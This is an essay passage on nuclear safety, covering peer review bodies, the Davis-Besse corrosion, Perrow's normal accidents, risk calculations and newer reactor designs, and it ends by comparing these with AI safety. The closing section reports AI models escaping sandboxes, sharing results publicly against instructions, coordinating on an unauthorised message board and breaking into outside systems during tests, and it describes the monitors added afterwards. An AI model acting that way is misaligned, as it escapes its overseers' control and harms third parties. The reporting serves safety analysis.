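After Chernobyl, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Like INPO, it sends teams of experienced staff to inspect one another's plants, but it has less power over its members. Its members answer to many different governments, some with weak regulators, and WANO had no equivalent of INPO's link between grades and insurance. In its early years, plants could choose whether to invite a review, and long gaps between reviews were common.

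TEPCO belonged to WANO before the Fukushima accident, but WANO's reviews concentrated on daily operation and largely left out whether a plant's design suited its site, so even a good review would probably not have dealt with the risk of a tsunami. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to have each plant reviewed every four years and widened the reviews to cover emergency planning and some aspects of design.

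### What the performance figures show

American reactors now shut down automatically far less often than they did when INPO began. In 1980 the median reactor did so about seven times per 7,000 hours of operation, or a little under ten months. By 2007, according to the NRC, the average reactor did so about once every two years. The rate has stayed well below one a year since.

Workers also receive much less radiation. In 1980 the workers at an average reactor received a combined dose of about 790 rem, compared with about 100 in 2007. The average worker with a measurable dose received about 0.1 rem that year, the same as the limit for members of the public.

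The capacity factor is the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. For American reactors it rose from 56% in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and was about 92% in 2024.

Fewer sudden shutdowns should make a serious accident less likely. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, explain that these shutdowns put extreme stress on equipment. They estimated the chance that a running plant would have an unplanned outage, and found that it fell after Three Mile Island.

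INPO's share of the improvement is harder to separate from the effects of new NRC rules and commercial pressure. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that unplanned shutdowns and worker doses had also fallen over two decades in every region and for every type of reactor. INPO had no authority over most of those reactors, although WANO had copied some of its methods.

Good routine safety figures can also hide a serious danger. The oil company BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded the prevention of everyday injuries but neglected the risk of explosions. Similarly, a nuclear plant can keep its workers' radiation doses low while the reactor vessel has an undetected crack.

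### Whether profit made plants less safe

From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent companies. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs through state-approved prices. An independent owner had to earn its money by selling electricity, so it lost more from every day a plant stood idle.

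*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011) describes two predictions about these sales. Some policymakers feared that companies seeking profit would ignore safety. Others expected them to manage the plants better, because a safety problem can lead to a long and expensive shutdown.

To test these predictions, Hausman compared the change at sold reactors with the change at reactors that had not changed hands:

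effect of sale = change at sold reactors − change at unsold reactors

Suppose unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.5 to 0.8 a year at reactors that were sold, and from 1.4 to 1.0 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales would be the difference between a drop of 0.7 and a drop of 0.4, or 0.3 fewer shutdowns a year. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed all the plants equally, such as a new NRC rule.

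In the published version, Hausman (2014) found that several measures of safety improved after the sales, while the plants generated more electricity. This is good evidence against the fear that the new owners would let routine safety slip. It depends on the assumption that sold and unsold plants would otherwise have changed in the same way, which may be wrong if buyers chose plants with the most room for improvement. The data consist mostly of common, minor events, since serious accidents are too rare to compare.

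The NRC and INPO still oversaw the sold plants, so the study only tests the effect of profit under strict supervision. It also covers a period when most owners expected to make money. Hausman notes that the fleet is ageing and that some plants may struggle to stay profitable. An owner about to close a plant has less reason to spend money on its future.

Profit gives owners a strong reason to prevent surprise shutdowns, but it also gives them a reason to postpone a planned one.

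### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve stuck open in 1977, later came close to an accident because its owner kept putting off a proper inspection. Its cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. If the water leaks and evaporates, it leaves the acid behind, and under some conditions the acid eats through ordinary steel. The lid of the reactor vessel is 6.6 inches of this steel with a thin stainless lining. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid to hold the machinery for the control rods.

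On 5 March 2002, a cracked nozzle tipped sideways during a repair at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, although the reactor's steel lid should have held it in place. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, workers then found a hole of 20 to 30 square inches through the full thickness of the steel. Only the lid's lining, less than a third of an inch thick, had been holding back water at almost 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost its cooling water, and only the emergency systems could have prevented a meltdown. The NRC later estimated that the plant had run about a 0.6% risk of core damage over the preceding year because of its condition.

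Engineers had known of the danger for about ten years. The first cracked nozzle of this kind was found at a French plant in 1991. American plant owners concluded in 1993 that inspectors walking around the plant would notice leaked acid long before it did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. But tests showed that acid in solution could remove about 4 inches of steel a year. At that rate a leak would get through the lid in 20 months, less than the two years between refuellings at Davis-Besse. Some NRC staff knew of these tests, but most did not.

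The plant's staff also had plenty of evidence. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC inspectors traced signs of the corrosion back to at least 1998. Boric acid and rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and acid built up on the air coolers and the lid, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. The staff treated these symptoms without finding the leak, partly to avoid interrupting production. The owner, FirstEnergy, later explained that the staff had expected other plants to have cracks first because theirs was relatively new. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC answered that the staff had taken the attitude that cracking "can't happen".

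The regulator made similar mistakes. The U.S. General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, found that the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" while the lid was corroding, and so had inspected the plant less. The NRC's senior resident inspector learned in 2000 that there was acid on the lid but did not tell his supervisor.

In 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks around several nozzles at Oconee, a South Carolina plant with reactors by the same manufacturer. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. By the end of November, every other plant of this make had found cracks. FirstEnergy still asked to delay its inspection until its planned refuelling in the spring. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then settled for a shutdown by 16 February. According to the General Accounting Office, the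 NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, yet even that estimate was above the level the NRC usually accepted.

INPO had been inspecting the plant since the early 1980s, but its visits did not prevent the corrosion either. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) describes a confidential INPO report leaked to The New York Times in November 2002. After the corrosion was discovered, INPO correctly blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem.

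The plant stayed shut for two years. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

FirstEnergy, the NRC and the wider industry had all assumed that dry acid on the lid was mostly harmless. Three sets of inspectors who share a mistaken belief give much less protection than three who judge independently, and adding a fourth who shared it would have helped very little. This resembles a common-cause failure in equipment.

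### The idea of safety culture

An advisory group to the IAEA coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. In 1991 it defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety the attention it deserves as an overriding priority. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, notes in *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) that the NRC's definition also mentions a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals". The group blames severe problems at the Millstone and Davis-Besse plants partly on managers who ignored or punished workers for raising concerns. One of the more concrete signs of a good safety culture is that staff can report faults without fear of punishment.

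Regulators have found it hard to measure how an organisation's behaviour affects safety. *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the NRC long believed that it should regulate plants and not people. It feared that managers would feel less responsible for safety if inspectors told them how to manage. After Three Mile Island and several later mishaps, it nevertheless paid social scientists to calculate how much an organisation's behaviour adds to the risk of an accident. It gave up in the mid-1990s because the results were inconclusive and the industry objected, and turned to numerical performance indicators, on which the Davis-Besse plant did well.

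At a 2004 hearing, Senator George Voinovich of Ohio criticised the NRC for refusing to assess its licensees' safety culture, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Oversight of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The NRC later added some of the earlier social research to its inspection programme. It cannot easily punish an attitude, but it can look for patterns in inspection findings, and it kept Davis-Besse shut until the owner had made extensive changes. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) therefore overstates the problem when it argues that the NRC still has almost no ability to enforce good management.

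### Perrow and his critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better management can't prevent every serious accident in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant. A system is complex, in his sense, if small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. Perrow thought that some combination of small failures would eventually cause a disaster in such a system.

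He added that no form of organisation suits such a system, because none can fully combine the two things it needs. Its complexity means that people on the spot must be free to improvise, since the rules don't cover what is happening, but its tight coupling leaves no time to debate, so it also needs strict central control.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disputed this in the 1980s. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, among them aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Whoever knows most about an urgent problem takes charge of it, and the officers resume command afterwards. Crews train constantly, and their superiors reward them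 for reporting their own mistakes. These organisations therefore seemed to combine central control with local judgement.

The Berkeley group mostly studied organisations that already had good safety records, so it could not show that the same habits would prevent accidents elsewhere. An aircraft carrier in peacetime also faces no commercial pressure to go ahead with a landing. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the group's theory and Perrow's against near misses with American nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's explained them better.

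The best evidence for Perrow's view in the reactor record comes from safety features that created new dangers, such as the loose liner that blocked the coolant at Fermi 1. Nichols and Wildavsky argue similarly in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes harmfully. Perrow's own main example was Three Mile Island, where several small faults combined and misled the crew. But the engineers' warnings after the 1977 event at Davis-Besse show that this combination was foreseeable.

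The corrosion at Davis-Besse fits Perrow's theory even less well. It took years and left visible deposits, and engineers already understood the mechanism. A better explanation is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept a fault because nothing bad has happened yet. The case is also a reason not to have too much confidence in high reliability, because the corrosion happened despite decades of training, peer inspection and public regulation.

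The fall in shutdowns and precursors supports the Berkeley group over Perrow on how often things go wrong, because the same plants, with much the same complexity, became far more reliable after people changed how they ran them. The fall does not refute Perrow's claim that accidents will still happen. Almost no record could, since a long run without an accident may only mean that the next one has not happened yet.

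The practical disagreement is about how rare accidents can become. A fleet of 400 reactors accumulates 20,000 reactor-years in 50 years. If there is an average of one large core melt per 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is 98%, but at one per 100,000 it is 18%. Perrow's word "inevitable" fits the higher rate much better than the lower one. He also thought a single nuclear accident could do so much harm that even a low rate was unacceptable, and having better operators cannot settle whether he was right about that.

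## Calculated risk and the claims for newer designs

When a company claims that its new reactor will suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, it is relying on calculation, because no design has run for anywhere near that long. Plants use thousands of similar pumps, valves and generators, so engineers have good data on how often these fail, and probabilistic risk assessment uses that data to estimate the risk of core damage.

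### How the calculation works

Analysts draw an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system could either work or fail. Imagine a plant that needs electricity to cool its fuel after shutdown. These numbers are only illustrative:

- The plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years.
- Each of its two diesel generators fails 2% of the time.
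- If both generators fail, the staff do not restore power in time in 10% of cases.

The core overheats only if all of this happens. If the two generators fail independently, the yearly frequency is:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million

Now add a 0.2% chance that one cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, disables both generators:

0.05 × (0.0004 + 0.002) × 0.10 = 0.000012, or 12 in a million

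The shared cause is only a tenth as likely as the failure of a given generator, yet it makes core damage six times as frequent. A third generator would make core damage 50 times rarer if all failures were independent, but if the shared cause disables all three, adding the third only lowers the frequency from 12 in a million to 10. The owner would do better to buy a pump that needs no electricity.

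These inputs are realistic. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) uses American data in which a plant loses outside power about 0.03 times a year. It assumes that common causes account for 2% to 20% of the failures in a system with backups. The example uses 10%. Across the paper's range, the answer varies from 4 to 22 in a million, so uncertainty about this one number changes the answer more than fivefold.

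Analysts estimate the failure rate of a system such as a generator with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to everything that could cause it, including a flat starter battery or a valve that a maintenance worker left closed. Wheatley and colleagues report that the full model of Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, has 4,260 fault trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation, and that only highly specialised experts can attempt to understand such models fully.

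When analysts multiply the probabilities, they may also assume that protections are as likely to be unavailable during a dangerous event as they are over the long run. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that this assumption makes estimates too low. For example, a backup generator that passes 98% of its monthly tests may be less reliable during a storm that brings down the power lines.

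### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked the AEC for its unpublished update of the Brookhaven accident study. The AEC refused, but promised a new study that would estimate the probability of accidents as well as their consequences, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the project. The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Rasmussen warned that the results might be inaccurate. About 60 people worked on the study over three years.

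The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. It found that core melts were more likely than engineers had expected, but that most would do less harm than people had feared. The most likely result of a melt was no deaths and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The worst accident in the study would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, but was expected only once in a billion reactor-years.

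The summary made the risk sound tiny by comparing it with familiar dangers. A hundred reactors, for example, were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. It also called it "significant" that plants of this kind had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. But that record was almost no evidence that melts were as rare as the study estimated. Even at one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times the study's estimate, there would have been an 82% chance of no melts in 200 reactor-years.

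Critics soon attacked the study, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). After a complaint from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. They praised the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty and assumed unrealistically good evacuations. The team had also not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and had examined only two plants, both running at full power.

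In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary, but its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979) supported wider use of the study's method. The utilities' research institute's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's risk estimates were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

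The accident at Three Mile Island came ten weeks after the NRC's statement. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were a bigger danger than large pipe breaks, and this accident involved a small leak. They had also correctly expected a containment to hold back most of the radioactivity for some time after a melt. But they had analysed a Westinghouse plant, not one by Babcock & Wilcox, and had not foreseen that operators would turn down the emergency pumps because of a misleading water level. A utility therefore could not have used the study to correct the mistake that melted the core.

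Wellock notes that the accident restored the study's reputation. According to the Federal Register (1995), both major investigations of the accident recommended that the NRC use calculations like the study's more widely. The NRC was slow to act on some of the study's findings. Rasmussen's team had identified a total loss of power as an important danger, but the NRC did not adopt a rule on it until 1988.

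The estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years was probably much too low for the plants of the 1970s. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum post, puts the operating experience before Three Mile Island at about 500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a melt in that time was 2.5%, and at the study's upper bound it was about 14%. One accident is weak evidence, but the precursors from those years, even without Three Mile Island, imply a rate about twenty times the study's estimate.

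Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's committee, later judged the study's frequencies "more or less right". His judgment is more plausible for the plants after the repairs and retraining of the 1980s. In 1990 the NRC published new calculations for five plants, and the results were similar but somewhat lower. For Surry in Virginia, one of Rasmussen's two plants, the new estimate was 4 in 100,000, with a range from 0.7 to 13.

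### The figures for newer plants

| Plant or design | Generation | Calculated core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | II | 57 |
| Surry, Virginia | II | 40 |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | II | 4.5 |
| Russian VVER at Kudankulam, India | III | 0.1 |
| French EPR | III+ | 0.7 |
| Westinghouse AP1000 | III+ | 0.5 |

The figures for the older plants come from Ayoub and colleagues, and those for the newer designs come from the companies that build or run them. The international targets are at most 100 per million for old plants and 10 per million for new ones. The figures for the new designs are at least 14 times lower than their target, and their calculated frequency of large releases is about ten times lower still. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calculates that large releases became 1,600 times rarer between the earliest Generation I designs and Generations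 III and III+.

The agency also warns against using such numbers to rank reactors of the same generation, because analysts include different causes of accidents and use data of different quality. Peach Bottom may look ten times safer than Sequoyah partly for that reason. The figures for the three American plants leave out earthquakes, floods and other external causes. Westinghouse considered these for the AP1000 and concluded that they add little risk. Ayoub and Sornette attribute nearly all the risk from existing reactors to such causes, so Westinghouse's conclusion deserves particular scrutiny.

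### Whether experience refutes the calculations

The physicist Suvrat Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, argues that the accident record rules out frequencies as low as those claimed for new designs. Counting Fukushima once, he finds six core-damage accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years that commercial plants had accumulated by the end of 2012. At the AP1000's calculated rate, the expected number would have been 0.008. Starting from the assumption that all accident rates are equally plausible, he calculates how likely it is that the true rate is as low as claimed:

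probability ≈ (claimed rate × reactor-years)^(n + 1) ÷ (n + 1)!

Here n is the number of accidents. For the AP1000's figure and six accidents, the result is 0.0078⁷ ÷ 5,040, or about 3 in 10 billion billion.

To allow for improvements in reactors, Raju repeats the calculation with an accident rate that falls as the industry gains experience, and still gets only about one in a trillion. But he assumes that the rate has fallen by a factor of 50 at most, which rules out the larger improvement that the manufacturers claim. If the rate is now 0.5 per million reactor-years, as claimed for the AP1000, his assumption means that it was never higher than about 25 per million, or one accident in 40,000 reactor-years. The record contradicts this, since the six accidents he counts give an average of about 390 per million, nearly 800 times the AP1000's figure.

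None of the six accidents involved an EPR or an AP1000. Two happened at French gas-cooled reactors and one at Chernobyl, and all three reactors differed greatly from the new designs. Raju has shown beyond reasonable doubt that past reactors were not as safe as manufacturers say the new ones are. This is a good answer to the Indian official who put the chance of an accident in the country at "1-in-infinity", but it cannot refute a calculation for a reactor that works differently.

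He is more persuasive about what the calculations leave out. One tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

An overlooked cause matters most when the calculated frequency is very low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Westinghouse's analysts missed something that damages a core once in 10,000 reactor-years. That possibility adds 1 in a million per reactor-year to the expected frequency, twice the total they calculated. Anyone who believes their total must be well over 99% sure that the analysts missed nothing of that size. Past models give no reason for such confidence, since the NRC's models failed to cover many significant precursors.

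The Boeing 787 airliner shows how wrong a calculated risk can be for a new product. Boeing estimated that the plane's lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. They did so twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimated rate.

Raju also thinks the manufacturers do not believe their own numbers, because they refused to accept liability for accidents in India. At the accident frequency claimed for Kudankulam, insurance for the maximum compensation under Indian law would cost only about 2,500 rupees a year per reactor. But a company may fear lawsuits and unlimited claims even if it thinks an accident is very unlikely, so the refusal is weak evidence of what engineers believe.

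*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds that nuclear events costing over a billion dollars have been about 100 times as frequent as calculated. But much of that cost comes from repairs and lost electricity, so core damage is not necessarily 100 times as frequent as calculated.

Defenders of the method mostly agree that the totals are unreliable. Wheatley and colleagues write that it is mainly useful for comparing designs, not for producing absolute figures, because nobody can prove that a list of possible accidents is complete. If an engineer compares two pumps for the same plant, any omissions affect both results and largely cancel out. Raju replies that Rasmussen set out to estimate the risk realistically, and that officials still quote the totals in public as if they were realistic estimates.

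Comparisons also fail when a cause left out of the calculation would affect one design more than the other. If a model leaves out floods, moving the generators from the basement to a hill doesn't lower the calculated risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that plant calculations cover damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel in storage pools, so they can't show whether moving that fuel into dry containers would make a plant safer. It has also criticised the NRC for setting no minimum standards for the calculations, a gap that the NRC partly filled with guidance in 2004.

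Regulators should use these calculations to find weak points and choose between repairs. They should not accept a total below one in a million as a reason to drop a containment or an evacuation plan, because those protections are meant for accidents that analysts failed to foresee.

### Passive cooling in the AP1000

The best argument for the newer designs is physical. Most Generation II plants need electric pumps to remove decay heat for days. The AP1000 can do it for three days with gravity, evaporation and the natural movement of warm water and air, which engineers call passive safety. If the plant loses both the grid and its diesel generators, this should happen:

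1. Electromagnets that hold up the control rods lose power, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.
2. Valves that need compressed air to stay shut open by themselves. Hot water from the reactor rises into a bank of tubes inside a large tank of cold water, gives up its heat, becomes denser and sinks back to the reactor.
3. After a few hours the water in the tank boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel, and gutters lead the water back to the tank.
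4. Water from another tank, on the roof, runs down the outside of the steel vessel and evaporates. Air flows in through vents, rises past the hot steel and carries the heat away.

The roof tank holds enough water to cool the reactor for three days. By the Way-Wigner formula, a reactor of this size gives off enough decay heat in that time to evaporate about 1,600 tonnes of water, and the tank holds nearly 3,000. After three days, the staff must refill it with a small pump. At Fukushima, three days would have given the operators time to bring in equipment.

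Passive cooling also explains why the calculated frequencies are so low. In the illustrative event tree, core damage occurred 12 times in a million years. If a passive system took over whenever the power was lost, and failed once in 1,000 times independently of the power loss, the frequency would drop to 0.012 times in a million years. But an earthquake strong enough to wreck the generators might also crack the roof tank, so the two failures might not be independent.

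Passive systems can also perform worse than their designers expect, because small differences in temperature and density push the water much more weakly than a pump does. After the NRC had approved the AP1000, Westinghouse found that less condensed water would return to the tank than it had assumed, and had to change the gutters. If a large pipe breaks, the reactor also depends on batteries and on valves opened by small explosive charges. The AP1000 is very probably much safer than a Generation II plant in a long power failure, but it is far less certain how much safer it is against all causes of accidents together.

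### Why experience cannot yet confirm the claims

If a type of reactor has had no accidents, the confidence that its true rate is below some limit is:

confidence = 1 − e^(−limit × reactor-years)

Confidence that the accident rate is below a given limit reaches 95% when the limit multiplied by the number of accident-free reactor-years equals 3. Showing that core damage occurs less than once in 100,000 reactor-years therefore takes about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The world has about 440 reactors, so the fleet would need nearly 700 years. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 470,000 reactor-years. Confirming the AP1000's figure would take almost 6 million reactor-years without an accident.

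The newest plants have little operating history. Going by their start-up dates, the six AP1000s in China and the United States had run for just under 40 reactor-years by December 2026, four EPRs for about 20, and six Russian VVER-1200s for about 40. South Korea's APR1400 and China's Hualong One, which some lists also count as Generation III+, add roughly 70. The total of about 170 reactor-years without core damage rules out only rates above about one per 57 reactor-years, and even the plants of the 1960s had a lower rate than that.

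Experience could refute the claims much sooner. If the AP1000's figure is right, there is a 0.05% chance of core damage in its first 1,000 reactor-years, so one such accident would discredit the calculation. Less serious faults can also show whether the assumptions are sound. In 2021, for example, the operator of Taishan 1, the first EPR to run, shut it down for about a year because of damaged fuel rods. The damage was an early sign that the design could behave in ways its builders had not expected.

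### Small modular reactors

Many developers now want to go back to small reactors. A small modular reactor usually generates up to 300 megawatts of electricity, and its builder hopes to make most of it in a factory. Guerra and Khlaaf count 62 such designs in development and only five reactors in operation. The five include two on a Russian barge, in commercial operation since 2020, and two gas-cooled reactors at Shidaowan in China, in commercial operation since 2023. Together, these four have run for only about 20 reactor-years.

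Small size again makes decay heat much easier to handle. The American company NuScale plans to put its reactors in a pool of water that can absorb this heat without pumps or electricity. In tests at Shidaowan in 2023, engineers cut off the cooling at each of the two reactors while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat. Both cooled down without emergency systems or any action by the operators. These tests are better evidence than a calculation, but they cover only one kind of failure.

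The benefit is less clear for a whole plant. Replacing one AP1000 takes 14 of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors. If each had the same accident rate as the AP1000, the group would have 14 times as many accidents, each involving about a fourteenth as much radioactive material. The expected release would be the same, but the worst case would be much smaller if accidents affected only one reactor at a time. However, NuScale's designs put several reactors in one building with a shared pool and control room, so an earthquake or an operating mistake could affect many of them at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

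Factory production has a similar trade-off. Workers who build the same reactor many times should make fewer mistakes, and operators can share what they learn. But a hidden design defect would be in every copy. A fleet of 1,000 identical small reactors would accumulate experience quickly. Even so, it would have to run for 300 years without an accident to confirm an accident rate below one per 100,000 reactor-years.

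NuScale calculated that, in an early version of its design, causes inside the plant would damage a core about once in 3 billion reactor-years. At a frequency this low, even a very small chance that the model omits a cause matters more than all the causes it includes. Other developers propose to cool their reactors with liquid sodium or molten salt, which have the advantage of not needing high pressure. Engineers have much less operating experience with these coolants than with water, so the reactors' failure rates are harder to estimate. Some of that experience comes from accidents, such as those at Fermi 1 and the Sodium Reactor Experiment.

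The pressure on regulators that Guerra and Khlaaf warn about is most dangerous for the designs that differ most from existing plants. There is already a strong case that water-cooled small reactors are better protected against a loss of cooling.

How much safer the public becomes will also depend on where companies put these reactors. The AEC's small reactors of the 1950s stood in deserts or far from large towns, so both their size and their distance protected the public. Developers now want to build small reactors near factories, data centres and towns. In 2023 the NRC adopted a rule that lets their owners plan for emergencies in a much smaller area, in some cases no larger than the site, if they calculate that doses beyond it would be low. This is reasonable if the calculation covers the accidents that matter. If it misses one and that accident happens, more people will be living close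 to the reactor, and no one will have prepared a plan to evacuate them.

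## Whether early AI systems should be expected to be safer than later ones

Early reactors damaged their fuel far more often than later ones, but most early reactors were too small or too remote to harm many people. AI could follow the same course: early systems could fail often, and later ones could do more harm when they fail. People who compare the two technologies disagree mainly about whether developers can learn enough from the early failures to prevent the later ones.

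### Whether developers understand AI as Fermi understood the pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, are the most pessimistic. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than humans at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. One of their main reasons is that developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

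On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people stacking the bricks of Chicago Pile-1 without knowing anything about neutrons. Each small pile gets slightly warm, and the builders see no sign that the heat will keep climbing once a pile passes a certain size. Inspectors and rulebooks would not help, because nobody would know what to look for. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in much the same position, and cannot model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction.

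A fair test of this claim is how well developers can predict what their systems will do. Fermi's team predicted when the pile would become critical to within about a layer of bricks. AI developers did much worse in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admits that it saw no sign in its pre-release tests of the misbehaviour it later found in several break-ins. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release. This has exposed at least one kind of cheating in advance. But the method forecasts from past use and provides no theory of when a more capable model will start to behave differently.

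Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap in understanding, but they overstate how much understanding contributed to Chicago Pile-1's safety, since the pile also had several means of shutdown. Understanding also did not prevent the accidents at SL-1 and Windscale. Engineers knew the physics behind both, but a man at SL-1 still pulled a control rod out too far, and the operators at Windscale could not tell how hot the core was.

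If anything, these cases suggest a worse outlook for AI. People with a good theory and several means of shutdown still had accidents, so people with a weaker theory should expect more of them. A theory can also be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Castle Bravo, an American test in which a thermonuclear bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers thought one form of lithium in the fuel was inert.

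Ignorance did not always lead to disaster, however. Half the core of EBR-I melted because of an effect its engineers did not understand, but the reactor was tiny and in a desert, so nobody was hurt. Later designers learned from the accident, and people who favour releasing AI gradually hope to learn from failures in the same way.

### Learning from small failures

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it used to expect one sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

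OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI let some of its staff use under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. Once, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It then posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company.

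OpenAI withdrew the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access.

This resembles the way the NRC uses precursors, and it is good evidence that developers can learn from failures. But OpenAI judged its own success, on a small set of cases. It published the account on 20 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Brief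 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The lessons OpenAI had learned from its staff's use of one model had not prevented this much worse failure during a security test.

Developers can also learn only from failures they notice, and a break-in by an AI model is easier to overlook than a melted reactor core. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its security tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of test runs, but the search missed some. In August it found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

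The other condition is that people survive the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on their If Anyone Builds It website, that when a nuclear plant explodes, the rest of the world can learn from it and do better. They think a superintelligence that turned against people would leave nobody to learn. Yudkowsky calls building it the "first critical try" and wrote about the subject again in a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI*.

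Readers discussing that essay quote several researchers who have criticised the idea. Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot about controlling AI from trial and error. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch the problem early. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this, and that the important question is whether developers will learn enough before the attempt they cannot repeat.

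The dispute is therefore about how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a sharp divide between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. He argues that if capability grows in small steps, each generation can help developers make the next one safe.

Lessons from small reactors only partly applied to large ones. Small emergency cooling tests in Idaho gave a different result from tests at the larger LOFT reactor, and experts who had trusted the containments at small plants could not be sure that containments would hold at large ones. OpenAI's sandbox failed in a similar way. It had held earlier models partly by luck, and then a more persistent model found its weakness.

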